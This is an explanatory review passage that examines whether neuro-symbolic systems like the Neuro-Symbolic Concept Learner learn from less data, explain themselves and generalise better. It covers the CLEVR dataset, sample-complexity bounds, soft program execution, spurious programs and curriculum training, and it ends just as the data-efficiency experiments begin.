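# Do neuro-symbolic systems learn from less data, explain themselves and generalise better? The evidence from concept learning

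## The three claims and what would count as evidence

Neuro-symbolic artificial intelligence combines two older ways of building intelligent systems, neural networks and symbolic programs. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. It is trained on examples by adjusting the weights until its outputs match the right answers. A symbolic program works with named things and explicit rules, such as "keep only the red objects" or "count what is left", which a person can read and check. A neuro-symbolic system, or hybrid, has both a neural network and an explicit symbolic part. It is usually compared with an end-to-end network, which goes from input to answer with no explicit symbolic part.

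*Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) traces neuro-symbolic AI to a 1943 paper by McCulloch and Pitts, which predates AI as a field, and describes the hope behind it as a "best-of-both worlds scenario". *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* (2025) explains that hope. Rule-based systems needed people to define the rules for every task and coped badly with messy real-world data. Deep neural networks removed the need to define rules by hand, but they needed a great deal of data, and their answers were hard to explain. Hybrids of the two should therefore be efficient with data, explainable and able to generalise.

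Each claim needs a definition before anyone can test it. Data efficiency is the accuracy a system reaches for a given amount of training data, counting every kind of label. Interpretability is how accurately people can see, predict or correct the way a system reaches its answers. Abstraction means applying learned concepts or rules to combinations, sizes or tasks that did not occur in training. Its best-studied form is compositional generalisation, which means understanding new combinations of known parts.

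Researchers who build hybrids differ in how confidently they make these claims. In *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts*, Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu (2025) list four advantages of their approach: data efficiency, compositional generalisation, continual learning and the transfer of concepts to new tasks. They write that applications in vision, language and robotics have demonstrated all four. They do not list interpretability, though they do call the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner, a 2019 hybrid that learned colours, shapes and spatial relations from pictures and questions, "interpretable". Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*. They call it a "research hypothesis" that explicit knowledge could reduce what a network has to learn, and they also treat generalisation beyond the training data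 as a hypothesis.

### One picture and one question

In an example from *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016), a picture shows a small brown cube on a plain floor, with a grey cylinder behind it and a large brown cube at the back. The question is "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?"

An end-to-end network turns the pixels and the words into lists of numbers, combines them through its layers and produces a score for every answer it can give. If training went well, "brown" gets the highest score. All the values between input and answer are unlabelled numbers.

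A typical hybrid takes more steps. A neural network first converts the picture into an object-based representation, a list of separate objects with numbers describing each one. To decide whether an object is a cube, the system compares those numbers with a concept embedding, a learned list of numbers that stands for "cube". (A concept here is any category, property or relation that a system can recognise and reuse.) Meanwhile a semantic parser translates the question into a program. It builds the program from a domain-specific language, or DSL, which is a small set of operations that people designed by hand. For this question the program is:

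`query_color(unique(filter_shape(cube, relate(behind, unique(filter_shape(cylinder, scene()))))))`

An executor then runs the program from the inside out. It takes all the objects in the scene, keeps the cylinders and checks that there is exactly one. Next it finds everything behind that cylinder, keeps the cubes, checks that there is exactly one, and reads off its colour.

### The CLEVR dataset

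Many of the experiments on hybrids use CLEVR, and its construction affects what they can show. Johnson and colleagues wanted a test that a system could not pass by exploiting accidental patterns in the data. They named it after Clever Hans, a horse of the 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people watching. A network can take similar shortcuts with ordinary collections of photographs and questions. If people mostly ask what covers the ground when there is snow on it, the network can learn to answer "snow" without looking at the photograph.

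So they made everything artificially. Each picture shows three to ten solids in three shapes (cube, sphere, cylinder), two sizes, two materials (shiny metal and matte rubber) and eight colours. Four spatial relations connect the objects: left, right, in front and behind. The everyday meaning of these words depends on context, so the researchers gave them a geometric one. They projected the camera's line of sight onto the floor, and one object is "behind" another if it lies further along that line. Two objects can also stand in a "same attribute" relation, for instance if they share a colour.

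The questions started out as programs. A generator picked one of 90 program templates, filled in values such as "red" or "left", ran the program on the true description of the scene to get the answer, and put the result into English with one of several sentence patterns, some of them written by crowd workers. It rejected questions with no unique answer and questions with needless clauses. The result was 100,000 images and 999,968 questions, of which 853,554 are unique. There are five broad types:

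| Type | Example | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Query an attribute | What color is the thing right of the red sphere? | a colour, shape, size or material |
| Compare attributes | Is the cube the same size as the sphere? | yes, no |
| Existence | Are there any cubes to the right of the red thing? | yes, no |
| Counting | How many red cubes are there? | 0 to 10 |
| Compare numbers | Are there fewer cubes than red things? | yes, no |

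To check for leftover cues, Johnson and colleagues trained a network on the questions alone, without the pictures. It scored close to 12.5% on colour questions, the rate expected from guessing among eight colours, and about a third on shape questions. Some bias remained in other question types, and the same network reached 60% on existence questions and 42% on counting. The best network given the pictures scored only 52% on counting, ten points more than the network without them.

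### Why a hybrid might need fewer examples

CLEVR's eight colours, three shapes, two materials and two sizes allow 96 kinds of object. A learner that treated each kind as a separate category would need examples of all 96. A learner that handles colour, shape, material and size separately has only 15 concepts to learn, and a single small red metal cube is an example of four of them. A ninth colour would widen the gap, adding twelve kinds of object but only one concept.

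Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu make the same argument about robots. The instruction "push the orange cylinder" splits into two object concepts and an action, so a system can learn "orange" from labelled images and "push" from recordings of robots, without examples of the whole phrase. In their account, the split acts as a strong prior, an assumption made before any data arrive. The 96-against-15 count also depends on such a prior, which is its weak point. Only a learner that already has the division into colour, shape, material and size can work with 15 instead of 96, and in most hybrids a person supplied that division, or at least the operations that presuppose it.

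Learning theory puts the argument in exact form. Call every rule that a learner could possibly end up with a hypothesis, and let H be the set of them, with |H| members. Suppose the learner always finds a hypothesis that fits all its training examples. If the number of examples m satisfies

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the hypothesis it finds will be wrong on no more than a fraction ε of future cases. Schapire and Mittal (2013), in *Theoretical Machine Learning*, give a short proof. Take a bad hypothesis, one that is wrong more than a fraction ε of the time. The chance that it nevertheless fits m independent examples is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no larger than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for m gives the bound.

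To apply the bound to CLEVR, suppose a learner must work out what an unknown word means from objects that a teacher marks "yes" or "no", and must be at least 95% accurate with 99% confidence (ε = 0.05, δ = 0.01). If the word could mean any collection of the 96 kinds of object, |H| is 2^96 and the bound gives 1,423 examples as sufficient. If the word must name one of the 15 concepts, |H| is 15 and 147 examples are enough, about a tenth as many.

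All of this depends on H containing the right answer. Suppose the word means "red or metal". None of the 15 concepts matches it, so a learner confined to them will keep making mistakes however many examples it gets. UW-Madison's lecture slides *Learning Theory Part 1* replace the factor 1/ε with 1/(2ε²) for a learner that cannot assume the right answer is in H. With the same numbers, the 15-concept learner now needs 1,463 examples, slightly more than the unrestricted learner did. Even then, the guarantee is only that its future error will be at most five percentage points above its training error, which may itself be large. Prior knowledge saves data when it is correct, but the bound cannot show whether it is.

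The bound gives a sufficient number of examples, but such bounds are generally not tight, according to the same slides, so a network with an enormous H may in practice learn from far fewer examples than the formula gives. The bound also assumes that future cases come from the same source as the training examples, so it has no bearing on abstraction.

It also assumes a teacher who labels the concept to be learned. Many hybrids get labels only for the final answer, such as "brown", and must infer what "cube" and "behind" mean. *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2025) covers that case. Its central theorem is that success depends on whether the hypotheses that fit the training answers agree on what the concepts mean. A moderate number of examples is enough if they do. But if two hypotheses fit perfectly and assign different meanings, no further data of the same kind can distinguish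 them.

### Why a hybrid might be easier to understand

The argument for interpretability is that people can inspect the program's steps. For the question about the cube behind the cylinder, a hybrid can print which object it took for the cylinder, which objects it placed behind it, and which of those it counted as a cube. If the answer is wrong, a person can look for the step that went wrong. Marra and colleagues add that people can also correct a mistaken symbol and run the program again.

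Their two conditions are that the symbolic reasoning stays simple enough to follow and that the symbols mean the same to the network as to the person. The record accurately shows what the executor did, but not how the neural part came to label a patch of grey pixels "cylinder". Most errors may arise in that labelling step.

The example picture shows why the second condition is needed. Both cubes are brown, so a system that ignored "behind the cylinder" would still answer correctly. Johnson and colleagues found that many CLEVR questions have a shorter version that gives the same answer on the same picture. A system that learns from final answers alone can therefore settle on a wrong meaning for a concept without being penalised in training, a failure known as a reasoning shortcut. Its printed steps would look just as orderly as those of a sound system. Since interpretability concerns what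 people can do with a system, the evidence for it has to come from people, or at least from checking the intermediate symbols against the truth, rather than from the existence of a readable program, which is a feature of the design.

### Why a hybrid might cope with new combinations

Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu distinguish generalisation to new combinations of concepts from generalisation to scenes with a different number of objects. They expect a hybrid to handle both because its structure matches that of the domain. Suppose a system has seen purple spheres, purple cylinders and cubes in other colours, but never a purple cube. In a program, "keep the purple things" and "keep the cubes" are separate operations, and running one after the other works whether or not the pair occurred in training. Similarly, an instruction to count a set does not change when the set grows from three objects to ten.

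Johnson and colleagues built a test of the first case into CLEVR. In Condition A, all cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow and all cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan, while spheres can be any colour. In Condition B, cubes and cylinders swap palettes. They trained networks on A and tested them on both. On questions about the colour of cubes and cylinders, their best network's accuracy fell from 85% in Condition A to 51% in Condition B, because it had learned to associate each shape with certain colours. On questions about the material of the same objects, its accuracy fell only from 90% to 81%. So for these networks, which had no symbolic part, the loss of accuracy depended on which attributes had gone together in training.

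The result supports the account that advocates of hybrids give of the problem, but it does not show that hybrids solve it. "Keep the purple things" has a fixed meaning in a hybrid's program, but a neural network still decides which objects are purple. If that network has seen purple only on curved surfaces, its embedding for "purple" may also partly encode curvature, and the program will then correctly combine faulty concepts. Marra and colleagues cite encouraging results in structured settings, including hybrids that generalised from adding short numbers to adding longer ones, and from fewer to more disks in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They also call for research into how far such gains depend on whether the built-in knowledge still holds in the new setting.

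### An early audit of the claims

In *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?*, Hamilton, Nayak and colleagues (2022) narrowed 21,462 search results from the preceding three years down to 59 studies of systems that process language. They then recorded which of five goals each study reported meeting.

| Goal | Studies reporting it, of 59 |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34 |
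| Interpretability | 20 |
| Generalisation outside the training distribution | 15 |
| Less training data | 15 |
| Transfer to new domains | 12 |

The reviewers' short answer was "we are not there yet". Twelve studies met none of the five goals and one met them all. Only five studies, including the Concept Learner, reported lower data needs, interpretability and generalisation together.

These counts are out of date because the studies predate hybrids built around large language models. The counts are also unreliable. Hamilton and colleagues relied on each study's own report of whether it had met a goal, which makes the field look better than it is, but many of the studies were not aiming at these goals, which makes it look worse. A more serious problem for comparing systems is that almost every study used its own dataset. All of them reported results that matched or beat their benchmarks,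 but the reviewers could not rank any of them against each other. More than 80% left out their source code or the details of the computing setup.

### What a fair test requires

Differences in labels are the easiest problem to overlook when comparing a hybrid with an end-to-end network. Two systems may learn from the same number of pictures while one of them also receives a program for every question. In *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner*, Mao, Gan and colleagues (2019) provide a useful table of the extra labels used by each system they discuss. Two earlier systems used 700,000 programs, another used about 200 programs plus the attributes of the objects, and the Concept Learner used neither programs nor attributes. A full count would also include boxes that mark where the objects are, which the table omits even though the Concept Learner's object detector had learned from pictures with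 such boxes.

Knowledge built into a system's design is harder to count than labels, and it matters at least as much. CLEVR's questions are generated by programs, so a hybrid whose DSL contains the same operations already has much of the plan used to build the test. Johnson and colleagues warned that a hand-crafted system with explicit knowledge of the CLEVR universe might do well and still fail to generalise to the real world. *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (2025) shows how much results can depend on which operation the designers build in. It compared hybrids with a purely neural method on sets of three handwritten digits. With 5% of the training data, the hybrids had a very large lead when the task was to add the digits. When the task was to count how many were a 3 or a 4, the gap was smaller and both methods passed 90%. Some of the lead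 in the first task must come from the hybrids not having to learn addition. A fair test gives the competing method the same knowledge in a form it can use, such as extra training examples, or removes the knowledge from the hybrid and measures the drop in performance.

The rival also has to be a strong one. Beating the networks of 2016, which scored 52% on counting, is little evidence that a hybrid would beat later networks. The rival should also be well tuned, because researchers tend to tune their own system more carefully than the one they hope to beat. For the original CLEVR comparison, Johnson and colleagues tuned each network separately on a validation set and ran it once on the test set, which is a reasonable standard for other comparisons.

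Finally, a claim about abstraction needs test data that differ from the training data in a way the experimenters state beforehand. CLEVR's ordinary test set does not meet this requirement, because its pictures, though new, come from the same generator as the training pictures, and about 12% of its questions also occur in the training set. The palette swap between Conditions A and B is a suitable test because the change is exactly specified. Scenes with more objects or questions with longer programs would also be suitable. These changes test different things, so a hybrid trained on scenes with five objects may handle ten and still get the purple cube wrong.

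## How the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner works

The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner of 2019 has the three parts of a typical hybrid: a perception module that finds and describes the objects in a picture, a semantic parser and an executor. *Neural-Symbolic VQA* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2018) described an earlier system, NS-VQA, with the same three parts. NS-VQA answered CLEVR questions almost perfectly, but training it required a full description of every object in the training pictures and a set of sample programs. Most of what was new in the Concept Learner's design allowed it to learn without either.

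### NS-VQA, the supervised predecessor

NS-VQA converted each picture into a table with one row per object, giving its size, shape, material, colour and position. Mask R-CNN, a widely used network, outlined the objects and supplied most of their attributes, and a second network, ResNet-34, estimated their coordinates. Yi and colleagues trained both on 4,000 CLEVR-style pictures that they generated themselves, because the original dataset has no outlines. Mask R-CNN sorted objects into 48 classes, one for each combination of shape, material and colour, such as "blue rubber cube". This part of the system therefore treated each combination as a separate category, which hybrids are supposed to avoid.

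NS-VQA's parser was a network that read the question word by word and wrote the program one operation at a time. It first learned from 270 questions with their correct programs, three for each of CLEVR's 90 question templates. It then trained on questions and answers only, receiving a reward whenever its program produced the right answer.

The executor was a set of ordinary Python functions. One worked example uses a picture of six objects and asks for the material of a grey ball that is the same size as the cylinder. The shape filter keeps object 3, the only cylinder, and the same-size function returns objects 1 and 4. The filters for grey and for spheres then leave only object 1, and the last function reads "rubber" from its row.

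In each of these steps, an object is either in the set or out of it. That makes the record easy to read, but it also means that the perception module cannot learn from wrong answers. Neural networks learn by computing how a tiny change in each weight would change the error. If the detector has labelled a cylinder "cube", a tiny change in its weights usually leaves the label, and therefore the answer, unchanged. NS-VQA's perception module could therefore learn only from labelled objects. The Concept Learner replaces the yes-or-no decisions with probabilities, so a small change in perception always has some effect on the answer.

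### From pixels to concepts

The Concept Learner also starts with Mask R-CNN, but uses it only to get a box around each object, not the object's attributes. ResNet-34, pretrained on the photograph collection ImageNet, then computes one set of numbers from the region inside each box and another from the whole picture, and the system joins the two. The system needs the whole picture because size and position are relative. For example, a small cube near the camera can fill as many pixels as a large one at the back.

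The resulting list describes everything about the object at once. To separate colour from shape, Mao and colleagues gave the system an attribute operator for each attribute, a small network that maps the object's numbers into a space reserved for that attribute. "Red" is a concept embedding in the colour space, and "cube" is one in the shape space. The system compares object and concept by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. It converts the similarity into a probability:

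Pr[object i is a cube] = σ((⟨ShapeOf(oᵢ), v_Cube⟩ − γ) / τ)

Here oᵢ is the list of numbers for object i, ShapeOf is the shape operator, v_Cube is the embedding for "cube", and the angle brackets stand for cosine similarity. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) maps any number to between 0 and 1. The constant γ sets the similarity at which the probability is one half, and τ sets how sharply the probability rises with similarity. With γ = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, chosen here for illustration, a similarity of 0.8 gives a probability of 0.95, and a similarity of 0.2 gives 0.05.

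The full formula in the paper's appendix also covers which attribute a concept belongs to. Each concept has a set of weights b, one per attribute, that add up to one:

Pr[object i is red] = σ(Σₐ bₐ · (⟨uᵃ(oᵢ), v_Red⟩ − γ) / τ)

The sum is over the attributes a, and uᵃ is the operator for attribute a. If all the weight for "red" is on colour, the formula reduces to the simpler one.

For a relation such as "left of", the system joins the numbers that represent two objects and compares the result with the relation's embedding. To check whether two objects have the same colour, it compares them directly in the colour space, without using a concept embedding.

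People supplied the list of attributes, and the system learned the operators and embeddings in training. The division into colour, shape, material and size, which lets 15 concepts describe 96 kinds of object, is therefore built into the network. However, giving each attribute its own space does not guarantee that the system will keep the attributes separate. Mao and colleagues found that if it learns everything from pictures in which colour and shape are correlated, it comes to judge shape by colour.

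### From words to a program

The DSL has 13 operations. Each has typed inputs and outputs, so the result of one can go into another only if the types match.

| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| Scene | all objects in the picture |
| Filter | the objects in a set that have a given concept |
| Relate | the objects that stand in a given relation to one object |
| AERelate | the objects that share a given attribute with one object |
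| Intersection | the objects that are in both of two sets |
| Union | the objects that are in at least one of two sets |
| Query | an object's colour, shape, material or size |
| AEQuery | whether two objects share a given attribute |
| Exist | whether a set contains anything |
| Count | the number of objects in a set |
| CLessThan, CGreaterThan, CEqual | whether one set has fewer, more or as many objects as another |

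In the Concept Learner, the filter operation takes the concept as an argument, so adding a ninth colour to CLEVR would require only another embedding. NS-VQA had 15 separate filter functions, one for each of CLEVR's colours, shapes, materials and sizes, and would have needed a sixteenth for the new colour.

In the Concept Learner, only the recognition of concepts is neural. Operations such as filtering and counting are fixed functions with nothing to learn. Mao and colleagues stress this point in their 2025 overview, where they contrast their approach with neural module networks. These older systems also assemble an answer from modules, but their modules are neural networks that must be trained. Mao and colleagues credit the separation of learned concepts from fixed operations for much of the gain in data efficiency and generalisation.

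Before a question such as "What is the color of the cube right of the red matte object?" reaches the parser's network, hand-written rules pick out the concept words and replace each with its type. The rules also merge neighbouring words such as "red matte object" into a single item. The question becomes roughly "What is the ATTRIBUTE of the OBJECT-CONCEPT RELATION of the OBJECT-CONCEPT?" The system knows CLEVR's concept words and their types beforehand. The parser can handle a new colour word because, once the rules mark it as an object concept, it looks the same as "red".

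A recurrent network called a GRU then reads the simplified question in both directions and condenses it into one list of numbers, the parser's starting state. From there the parser builds the program as a tree, from the top down. One small network picks an operation. If the operation needs a concept, a second network picks one from those that occur in the question. A third network computes a new state for each remaining input, and the whole procedure starts again from that state. No operation needs more than two such inputs, so the tree never splits into more than two branches at a time. For this question there is only one branch, and the parser picks Query with "color", Filter with "cube", Relate with "right", Filter with "red matte" and finally Scene, which ends the branch:

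`Query(Color, Filter(Cube, Relate(Right, Filter(Red Matte, Scene))))`

### Running the program on uncertain objects

The executor represents a set of objects as a mask, which lists the probability that each object in the picture belongs to the set. Suppose the picture shows, from left to right, a red rubber sphere, a green metal cube and a blue rubber cylinder. (CLEVR also calls rubber "matte".) The probabilities in this example are invented, but the formulas come from Mao and colleagues.

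| Step | Red rubber sphere | Green metal cube | Blue rubber cylinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Filter(Red Matte) | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Unique | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Relate(Right) | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Filter(Cube) | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| Unique | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Scene gives every object a 1. Filter compares an object's number in the incoming mask with the probability that it has the concept, and keeps the smaller of the two. If a sphere, a cube and a cylinder have probabilities of 0.95, 0.10 and 0.05 for "red", and 0.90, 0.15 and 0.92 for "matte", then filtering for both leaves the sphere with 0.90, the cube with 0.10 and the cylinder with 0.05. The cylinder ends up with 0.05 despite its 0.92 for "matte", because taking the minimum means a high score on one concept can't make up for a low score on another.

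The phrase "the red matte object" refers to a single thing, and Relate needs a single object to start from. A step called Unique turns the set into one object. The DSL does not list it as an operation, because the executor inserts it wherever an operation needs one object. Unique takes the logit of each number, log(p/(1 − p)), and applies the softmax function, which makes the results positive and scales them to add up to one. This is the same as dividing each object's odds by the total odds. Here the odds are 9, 0.11 and 0.05, so the sphere's number rises from 0.9 to 9/9.16, or 0.98, making it almost certainly the object the question refers to.

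Relate scores each object by adding up the probabilities that it is to the right of the sphere, the cube and the cylinder, each weighted by how likely that shape is to be the intended reference. If the cube has a probability of 0.95 of being to the right of the sphere, and the sphere's weight is 0.98, the cube scores 0.98 × 0.95 plus two tiny terms, or about 0.93. The cylinder, which is further right, scores 0.96.

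Filter(Cube) then lowers the cylinder's value to 0.08, the probability that it is a cube, and a second Unique step puts 99% of the weight on the green cube. Finally, Query calculates each object's colour probabilities and averages them across the objects using these weights. Suppose the cube's colour scores are 0.95 for green, 0.10 for red and 0.05 for the other six colours together. Query divides each score by their sum, 1.10, and the answer "green" gets a probability of 0.86.

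Other questions end with a different operation, such as Exist, which takes the largest number in the mask, or Count, which takes the sum. For the red objects in this picture, they would give 0.95 and 1.10. Comparisons between sets apply σ to a difference of sums, with constants that place the yes/no boundary halfway between two whole numbers. The probability of "fewer" is 0.88 if the second set has one more object than the first and 0.12 if the sets are the same size.

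After training, users can round the probabilities to yes or no, and the executor then works like the one in NS-VQA. It can also stop when a question makes no sense for the picture. One example question is about the colour of "the big metal object" in a picture with more than one, and the executor reports an ambiguous reference instead of returning an answer.

The soft versions are a compromise between logic and trainability, and the choice of formula affects what the system can learn. In *NeSyCoCo*, Kamali, Barezi and Kordjamshidi (2024) criticise the minimum and the softmax in LEFT, a later hybrid in which a large language model writes the programs. Their objection to the minimum also applies to the Concept Learner's Filter. For the red sphere, the smaller score is the 0.90 for "matte", so a correction from the sphere adjusts "matte" and leaves "red" untouched. Kamali and colleagues multiply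 the scores instead, so that a correction can adjust both concepts at once. However, multiplying lowers the combined score as concepts are added. Four concepts that each score 0.9 multiply to 0.66, while their minimum stays at 0.9.

They object to the softmax because of how it handles expressions that fit several objects. If two objects have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, Unique gives them 0.69 and 0.31, so a small difference in perception becomes a large one in the reasoning. This does limited harm on CLEVR, where "the cube" in a question always refers to exactly one cube, but it matters more when people speak loosely.

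The basic design can be adapted to data other than pictures. *Neuro-Symbolic Decoding of Neural Activity* (2026) applies it, through LEFT, to questions about what a person in a brain scanner was looking at. Each concept has a small network that scores regions of the recorded brain activity instead of objects in a picture, and a differentiable executor combines the scores according to the question's structure.

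### Learning from answers alone

Each training example consists of a picture, a question and the right answer. Training adjusts the weights of the perception module and the parser to make the right answer as probable as possible, averaged over the programs the parser might produce. The two sets of weights need different training methods.

Ordinary gradient descent is enough to train perception. The executor consists of minimums, sums and similar functions, so gradients can pass from the error in the answer back through every step to the concept embeddings, the attribute operators and ResNet-34. In the example, "green" has a probability of 0.86 and should have 1. The correction moves the cube's colour closer to the embedding for "green" and further from the one for "red". It also raises the probability that the cube is right of the sphere, and that the sphere is matte. Nobody has to label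 any object "green" or "matte", because the program determines which concepts the answer depends on and therefore which ones are corrected.

This works only if the program is right, and the parser's choices are not open to the same treatment. An operation is either Filter or Relate, with nothing in between for a gradient to follow. Mao and colleagues therefore trained the parser with REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning. The parser draws a program at random according to its current probabilities, the executor runs it, and the reward r is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The average update is

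E[r · ∇ log Pr(P)]

where P is the program, ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the parser's weights, and E is the average over the programs that the parser might draw. A program that earns a reward becomes more probable, and a program that earns none changes nothing directly.

Random draws give a noisy signal, and early in training most programs earn no reward. Once the perception module is accurate enough to be held fixed, Mao and colleagues replace the draws with an exhaustive search. They list all valid programs for a question, run each on the picture and keep those that give the right answer. The parser then learns from these programs in place of the labels that people had to provide for NS-VQA. The search takes computing time, and some of the programs it keeps may give the right answer without being a correct reading of the question.

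### Programs that are right by luck

The green cube is the only cube in the three-object picture, so a program that looks up the cube's colour and ignores the red matte object also returns "green". In *From Language to Programs*, Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017) call such programs spurious because they are incorrect but give the correct result by coincidence. *Neural Symbolic Machines* (2016) has an example from questions about a database of facts. If a person died in the town where they were born, a program that looks up their place of birth will correctly answer a question about their place of death.

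Programs that reach the right answer by coincidence can far outnumber correct ones. Guu and colleagues worked with sentences that describe changes to a small world, such as a man in a yellow hat moving to the left of a woman in blue. For each training example, they found at least 1,600 programs on average that led to the right final state, but almost none captured what the sentences meant. A parser that learns from one of these wrong programs also learns wrong meanings for words. In their example, the parser would learn to connect "man in the yellow hat" with a red shirt because the man was wearing one.

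Mao and colleagues distinguish spurious programs from equivalent ones. To find out whether the cube and the sphere have the same colour, a program can compare the two directly, or it can collect everything that has the cube's colour and check whether the sphere is included. These programs are equivalent because both are correct in every picture, so it does not matter which the parser learns. A program that looks for "the red thing left of the cube" when the question asks about "the red thing left of the sphere" is spurious, because the two phrases may pick out the same object in one picture and different objects in the next.

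By this standard, an NS-VQA program that Yi and colleagues present as spurious is harmless. The question asks for the colour of the thing in front of the brown thing, and the program adds a step that intersects the result with the set of all objects. That step never changes the result, so the program is clumsy but correct. Yi and colleagues found a more worrying problem in IEP, an earlier system that also generated programs but ran them with neural modules. IEP tended to produce long, wrong programs that still led to the correct answer, and after training on 9,000 annotated programs it recovered the true program only about half the time.

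The Concept Learner suppresses spurious programs by making use of the fact that the parser sees only the question. It has to give a program the same probability whatever the picture shows, and a spurious program will fail in some pictures. Let Q be the set of programs that give the right answer for a particular picture. The loss is

ℓ = Σ_{p∈Q} Pr[p] · (−log Pr[p])

where training treats the first factor, Pr[p], as a fixed weight. Programs that the parser already considers likely therefore get most of the update.

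Suppose the correct program gives the right answer for every picture and one spurious program does so for 30% of them. Without the weight, training rewards the two in the ratio 1 to 0.3, so the parser settles at 77% for the correct program and 23% for the spurious one. With the weight, training maximises the average chance of a right answer, Pr[correct] + 0.3 · Pr[spurious], which is highest when the correct program has all the probability.

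Guu and colleagues had already pointed out a danger in this kind of weighting. If the spurious program starts with a much higher probability than the correct one, it receives most of the update whenever it gives the right answer, and the correct program may never overtake it. This can happen in practice because parsers tend to start by giving short programs higher probability, and spurious programs are often short. In the calculation above, if the spurious program starts at 99%, the average update towards the correct one is about 25 times weaker than from an even start. Their remedy instead rewards all successful programs more equally.

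The exhaustive search removes part of the difficulty because it always includes the correct program, provided that perception is accurate. A parser that learns only from its own random draws may never try that program. The search does not change the weights, though, so the Concept Learner still depends on a reasonable start.

Other researchers have used the variety of pictures more directly. *Weakly-supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples* (2017) used a dataset in which each true-or-false sentence comes with four different images, and counted a program as successful only if it was right about all four. That lowers the chance of success by luck from 1/2 to 1/16. *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering* (Lee, Kim and Jung, 2023) runs the candidate programs on various inputs and discards those whose results are very different from the majority's.

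All of these except the majority vote need a training picture for which the spurious program gives the wrong answer. Without one, the spurious program earns as much reward as the correct one. Mao and colleagues' check on the parser has a similar limitation. They ran its programs on the true descriptions of the scenes and found more than 99.9% of the answers correct, but a program that is right by luck would also pass that test. Such consistent luck is unlikely across tens of thousands of CLEVR questions, but it becomes more likely when the data are less varied.

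### The order of the lessons

The perception module gets useful corrections only when the parser produces the right program, and the parser is rewarded for right programs only when the concepts are roughly correct. Neither condition holds at the start of training, so Mao and colleagues used a curriculum, which presents training examples in a fixed order from easy to hard, to solve the problem.

| Stage | Questions | What the system learns | What stays fixed |
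|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about single objects, e.g. the shape of the red object | colours, shapes, materials, sizes | – |
| 2 | simple questions with relations | relations, parsing of simple questions | attribute operators and object concepts |
| 3 | all CLEVR questions | parsing of complex questions | the perception module |
| 4 | all CLEVR questions | joint adjustment of all parts | – |

The pictures also get harder, starting with three objects and ending with ten. When a picture has only three objects and the question is as simple as "What is the shape of the red object?", there are few possible programs and few objects the answer could depend on, so even a poor parser and poor concepts will sometimes together produce the right answer for the right reason.

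Mao and colleagues also had to add a type of question, because the system learned relations poorly from the existing CLEVR questions. In those, a Filter always follows a Relate, as in "the cube right of the sphere", so the answer never depends on the relation alone. They wrote a new template for questions such as how many objects are left of the cube, where the answer depends directly on what "left" means.

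The researchers assigned questions to lessons by the depth of the underlying programs. The system never saw those programs, but sorting the questions required knowing how deep they were, so the curriculum contains some information about programs even though the training set contains none.

Mao and colleagues report that training failed without the curriculum. When they used pictures with many objects from the start, perception was no better than random guessing, even on questions from the first lesson. When they mixed simple and complex questions from the start, the joint training of perception and the parser did not converge.

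A later test suggests that a slightly different version of the Concept Learner can learn without a curriculum, though slowly. In *A Competence-aware Curriculum for Visual Concepts Learning via Question Answering*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2020) trained their own version on questions in random order. Its accuracy was still below 45% after 700,000 training steps, hardly better than after 70,000, and it converged only at around 1.2 million. With a fixed curriculum like the original one, it needed about 800,000. Their parser wrote programs as a sequence instead of a tree, and their reward was graded instead of 0 or 1. Either difference might explain why their version eventually learned and the original did not. Mao and colleagues may also have stopped training too early to see the original recover.

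Li and colleagues later replaced the hand-made order with an automatic one. They used item response theory, which school test designers use to estimate how hard questions are and how able pupils are from records of right and wrong answers. Each concept c has a difficulty b_c, and the system has a competence θ_c for it. The probability that the system recognises the concept correctly is σ(θ_c − b_c), and the probability that it answers a question correctly, ignoring guesses, is the product of these probabilities over all the concepts in the question. The method updates its estimates during training and leaves out questions that are currently too hard or too easy. With this method, training converged after about 400,000 steps.

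Colours had the highest estimated difficulty, because the system has to tell eight of them apart by subtle differences in appearance. Spatial relations had the lowest, since they depend only on position. Even so, the original curriculum postponed them to the second stage, because a question about what is left of the cube is of no use until the system can find the cube.

The automatic curriculum removes the need to rank questions by hand, but it requires knowing which concepts each question contains, and it treats those concepts as independent. That is reasonable for CLEVR's small vocabulary, but Li and colleagues expect trouble with photographs, where a system may have to handle more than 2,000 concepts. Some of these are nearly synonymous, like "huge" and "large", and others are subjective, like "busy" and "calm". In 2025, Mao and colleagues wrote that the approach still lacked a way to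 automatically design curricula that adapt as human learners do.

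## What the concept learner's experiments show

After training on all of CLEVR, the Concept Learner answers 99.2% of new questions correctly, only slightly better than the other systems. MAC, an end-to-end network that processes a question in a fixed number of steps, attending to certain words and regions of the picture at each one, reaches 98.9%. TbD (Transparency by Design) reaches 99.1%. It is also a hybrid, because it follows an explicit program, but each operation in that program is a neural network that has to be trained. People get 92.6%. Because these scores leave little room for improvement, Mao and colleagues learned more from experiments in which they withheld data from the systems, such as most of the pictures or some of the combinations.

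### Training on a tenth of the pictures

For the main test of data efficiency, Mao and colleagues trained the Concept Learner on 5,000 of the 70,000 pictures in CLEVR's training set, less than 10%. They also trained MAC, TbD and two variants of each on 10% of the data.

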